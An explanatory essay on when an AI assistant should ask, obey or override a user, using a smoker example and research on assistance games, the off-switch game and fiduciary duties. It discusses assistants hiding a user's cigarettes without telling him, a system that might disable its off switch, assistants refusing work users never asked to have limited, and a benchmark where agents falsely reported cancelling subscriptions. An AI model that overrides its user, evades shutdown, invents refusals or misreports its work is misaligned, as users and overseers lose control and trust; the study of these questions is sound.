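Asking a smoker whether he wants to quit is the best option when he is calm, but during a craving it is worse than not asking. An answer is useful only if it can change what the assistant does, and hiding the cigarettes is better than doing nothing when the chance that he wants to quit is above 8/13, or about 62 percent. If he says no when calm, that chance falls from 70 to 21 percent. If he says no during a craving, it falls only to 61 percent, where the two options are almost equally good. With these numbers, asking is better than acting at once only if his answer is right more than 76 percent of the time.

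A milder action, such as moving the cigarettes to the garage and telling him where they are, might do nearly as well. If that were worth +3 to a man who wants to quit and −1 to a contented smoker, its expected value would be 1.8, and the assistant would not have to ask him anything. He can undo it in a minute, so a wrong guess would do him little harm.

Telling a system to ask more often doesn't ensure that it asks at the right time. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act on a user's behalf, compared different instructions on two models. Telling them not to bother the user lowered success by 4 percentage points on both. Telling them to ask when unsure raised it by 3 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. The instructions changed the number of questions by at most 0.3 per task.

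### Assistance games

The calculation treats the smoker's answer as unreliable evidence of his preferences, but he may also be trying to help the assistant understand him. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot as partners in what researchers now call an assistance game. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the two interact. This gives the robot a reason to ask questions and the person a reason to teach it.

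In one example, a person makes two office items by hand, and a robot that has watched her then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, her best choice when working alone is two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if she makes two staples with the robot watching, it will conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

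The smoker may also be teaching the assistant. If he knows it is learning from him, he may give away a packet in front of it partly so that it will stop buying cigarettes.

A system that overlooks this possibility can become impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. Only one next move suits the shape she wants, and it is also one of two moves that suit the other shape. If the robot assumes that she is simply building, her move can at most double the odds it gives to her shape. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will then finish that shape, whatever she does. If the robot considers why she chose that move over the other, it can work out what she wants at once. The proof covers only tasks in which a single move can reveal what the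 person wants, and exact solutions to assistance games are generally too hard to compute.

These games assume that the person knows their own reward function and that it stays fixed. An ambivalent smoker has no settled preference to teach the system, and a present-biased smoker may teach it opposite preferences at different times of day.

### Whether to defer to someone who makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot aims only at what is good for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, letting them decide is never worse than the other two options, and it is better if the plan could turn out either good or bad for them.

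In the smoker example, hiding the cigarettes at once is worth 1.1. If he always judged correctly, he would allow the plan when it helped him and stop it otherwise, so letting him decide would be worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, before subtracting anything for the interruption.

Now suppose the assistant announces its plan after dinner. A contented smoker always refuses, and because of the craving, a smoker who wants to quit agrees only 20 percent of the time. Letting him decide is worth 0.7 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.7. By its own estimate, the assistant would do better to hide the cigarettes without telling him. Letting him decide would be the better choice only if a smoker who wants to quit agreed at least 31 percent of the time.

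For a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

advantage of deferring = σ² × r − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ is the plan's expected value, σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about that value, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. r is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value to them rises. Deferring is best when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions follow their interests closely. The paper's example of when not to defer is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

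They assume that human errors are random, which makes r smaller but keeps it positive. A craving could make r negative, because the worse the smoker's addiction is, the more he might gain from having the cigarettes hidden and the harder he might resist. When r is negative, deferring can't be the best option under the formula, however uncertain the assistant is.

This result is worrying because the assistant's belief that he is resisting out of craving comes from its model of his errors, which may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use. They note that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. A system with other sources might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself. The assistant has a month of records it could use this way.

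*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that receives a series of orders and can either follow them or do what it infers the person wants. If its model of the person is correct, a robot that makes the best use of its evidence does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never errs. The more often the person errs, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence.

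Disobedience can be harmful when a robot's model of the person is wrong. In one set of simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Suppose the smoker smokes mainly to see his neighbours on the balcony, but the assistant's model of him includes only pleasure and health. The assistant might attribute his smoking to a craving and hide his cigarettes.

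Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps in a robot's model. The robot obeys the first several orders, ten in their simulation, and counts how many would be the best choice under some set of values that its model allows. If too few would be, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. This check wouldn't reveal a mistaken theory of the smoker's cravings, because his orders for cigarettes would be the best choice for someone who loves smoking. For now, Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience.

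That recommendation doesn't settle whether the assistant should obey the man at breakfast or the man after dinner, when they give opposite orders.

### When an earlier instruction should bind

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He does beg, and they follow the earlier order.

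The crew had an easy decision. Ulysses had foreseen the later order and told them what to do about it. The song gave him no new reason to think that the rocks were safe, and the ropes would come off once the ship had passed. If the smoker says "never buy me cigarettes" after a coughing fit, he sets no end date and doesn't say what to do if he changes his mind. "If I ask for cigarettes after dinner this month, wait until morning" is much closer to what Ulysses told his crew.

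The case for enforcing the smoker's earlier limit is that he set it when he could judge well and intended it for the situation that has now arisen. The phone experiment showed that people do want such limits, but not that they want every limit to last forever. An instruction also doesn't deserve priority just because it came first, since the smoker could tell the assistant after dinner to buy cigarettes all month and ignore anything he says at breakfast.

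A delay can help distinguish a craving from a change of mind. Suppose the smoker asks for cigarettes one evening despite his limit, and the assistant thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he has changed his mind. It waits until morning and asks him again. If 95 percent of people who have changed their minds would repeat the request, but only 10 percent of those who had a craving would, a repeated request raises the chance that he has changed his mind from 20 to about 70 percent. The assistant should then lift the limit. The drawback of waiting is that a man who has changed his mind goes one evening without cigarettes.

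The smoker should therefore be able to revoke the limit himself, after a delay he agreed to when he set it. He might also give a friend the power to lift it. The assistant's maker shouldn't have that power if it earns money from cigarette sales. Some limits also need exceptions, since someone who sets a spending limit to stop gambling probably doesn't mean to rule out a taxi to hospital.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes a programmer who wanted to learn how to design a program and told an AI assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. This is only one case, and another person might have been annoyed, but the programmer had authorised the refusal. The paper also collects other public reports in which assistants refused requests or put conditions on them because of how they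 interpreted earlier conversations, such as a user's repeated "final attempts". Those users hadn't asked for any such limit.

An instruction given in advance can also protect a person from temptations offered by others. *SovereignPA-Bench* includes tasks in which an agent has to cancel a subscription while the company offers a discount or a pause. Whether these offers succeeded depended on whether the user's instructions included a sentence ruling them out. In 184 of the 440 obstructed attempts that ended without a cancellation, the agent falsely told the user that it had cancelled.

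### Simulated help for impatient people

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, adapted the doughnut-shop walks of Evans and colleagues to simulate a machine that helps a present-biased man. He asks a self-driving car to take him to a vegan restaurant and can take over at any time, at a cost that represents his reluctance to drive. The car doesn't know how impatient he is or how high this cost is, so it has to learn both from his reactions. If he is very impatient, the outcome depends on the cost:

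| Cost of taking over | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | He takes over and stops for a doughnut |
| 0.21 to about 0.4 | He accepts a detour that avoids the shop and takes two steps longer |
| Above about 0.4 | He lets the car take the shortest route to the restaurant |

In the middle range, the car first tries the shortest route, and he takes over. It then learns to take a detour, turning off before the doughnut is close enough to tempt him. The detour leaves him better off, and he can still refuse it.

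But the researchers specified that he preferred the vegan restaurant. The same reluctance to drive would stop a man who wanted a doughnut from getting one. Making it harder to take over from the car helps the first man at the expense of the second. In another simulation, the person understood the environment better than the machine, and his interventions taught it a better policy. The researchers knew which simulation they were running, but a real car would have to work out whether its passenger was correcting it or giving in to temptation.

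Other models make the same assumption about the goal. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) considers a helper who removes distracting tasks or adds shortcuts, comparable to hiding the cigarettes. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024), an AI system can temporarily make a person more patient, change their reward or leave them alone. Such models can help a designer choose a method once the person's goal is clear.

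### The duties of a fiduciary

The law already has rules for people who act on behalf of someone who can't easily supervise them. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, owes that person loyalty and care. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain how designers could apply these duties to AI systems. Loyalty means putting the person's interests ahead of the fiduciary's own. Care includes being well informed before deciding, which would favour asking the smoker at a calm moment over acting on a guess.

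Lawyers interpret loyalty in two ways. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the person's directions, while the best-interests model gives the fiduciary more discretion to decide what would serve the person. Benthall and Shekman prefer the best-interests model for AI, because people can't give complete instructions to a complex system and the system's design may manipulate the instructions they do give. They also don't think a user's consent is enough, because a system trained to get clicks can learn to present choices in a way that produces uninformed consent.

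They also discuss whether a fiduciary should correct preferences that are inconsistent over time. One scholar they cite argues that this could be a duty. They suggest a milder approach, in which a system infers a person's reward function using one level of patience, then recommends what the person would do if they were more patient. The smoker could still ignore the recommendation.

A legal standard could also settle some questions in advance. In many American states, a "prudent investor rule" requires trustees to invest according to modern portfolio theory. Benthall and Shekman imagine a court applying a similar "prudent user rule" to a social media company whose service is addictive. If the company argued that engagement showed what its users wanted, the court could find it negligent for relying on engagement.

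A general standard of prudence would give companies a reason to stop treating every click as a sign of value, but it can ignore what makes a person unusual. Under the prudent investor rule, for example, a trustee may not have to avoid companies that a client objects to politically. A prudent user presumably doesn't smoke, so an assistant held strictly to the standard could work against a contented smoker. Benthall and Shekman reduce this danger by limiting a fiduciary's duties to its role, so a shopping assistant wouldn't have a doctor's responsibility for the smoker's lungs. They also stress that the law in this area is unsettled.

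### The objection from paternalism

On one view, overriding the smoker is wrong even if it would make him healthier. He is an adult, he knows things about his life that the assistant doesn't, and hiding his cigarettes treats him like the toddler in the car. Even if he is content to smoke, he may have no way to convince the assistant, because it could interpret every protest as a craving. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns against paternalistic decisions that conflict with how users understand their own values, and recommends that users and assistants make decisions together.

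The opposing view is that an assistant that obeys him by buying cigarettes during every craving is helping the addiction. If he asked for help with quitting, refusing to buy them may be the more respectful choice.

Each side would change the numbers in the original decision. A critic of paternalism might say that overriding a contented smoker costs him 12, because the insult is worse than the assistant assumed. A defender might say that doing nothing costs a man who wants to quit 2. The results are:

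| Assumption | Hide at once | Do nothing | Ask in a calm hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.1 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Overriding a contented smoker costs him 12 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Doing nothing costs a man who wants to quit 2 | 1.1 | −1.4 | 1.77 |

Critics and defenders disagree about what the assistant should do if it can't ask, but under any of these numbers it should ask him when he is calm, if it can. The dispute is harder to avoid when his calm answer may be wrong, either because of errors in what people say they want or because the assistant has influenced what he wants. For example, the woman with an eating disorder may calmly give the same wrong answer every time.

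In such cases, an assistant can refuse to help without trying to control the person. It can decline to plan dangerously small meals for her without trying to control what she eats, and decline to buy cigarettes for the smoker without hiding the ones he already has. If the assistant has misread him, he only has to buy his cigarettes himself. But if it has read him correctly, refusing protects him less than hiding the cigarettes would, because he can still walk to the shop.
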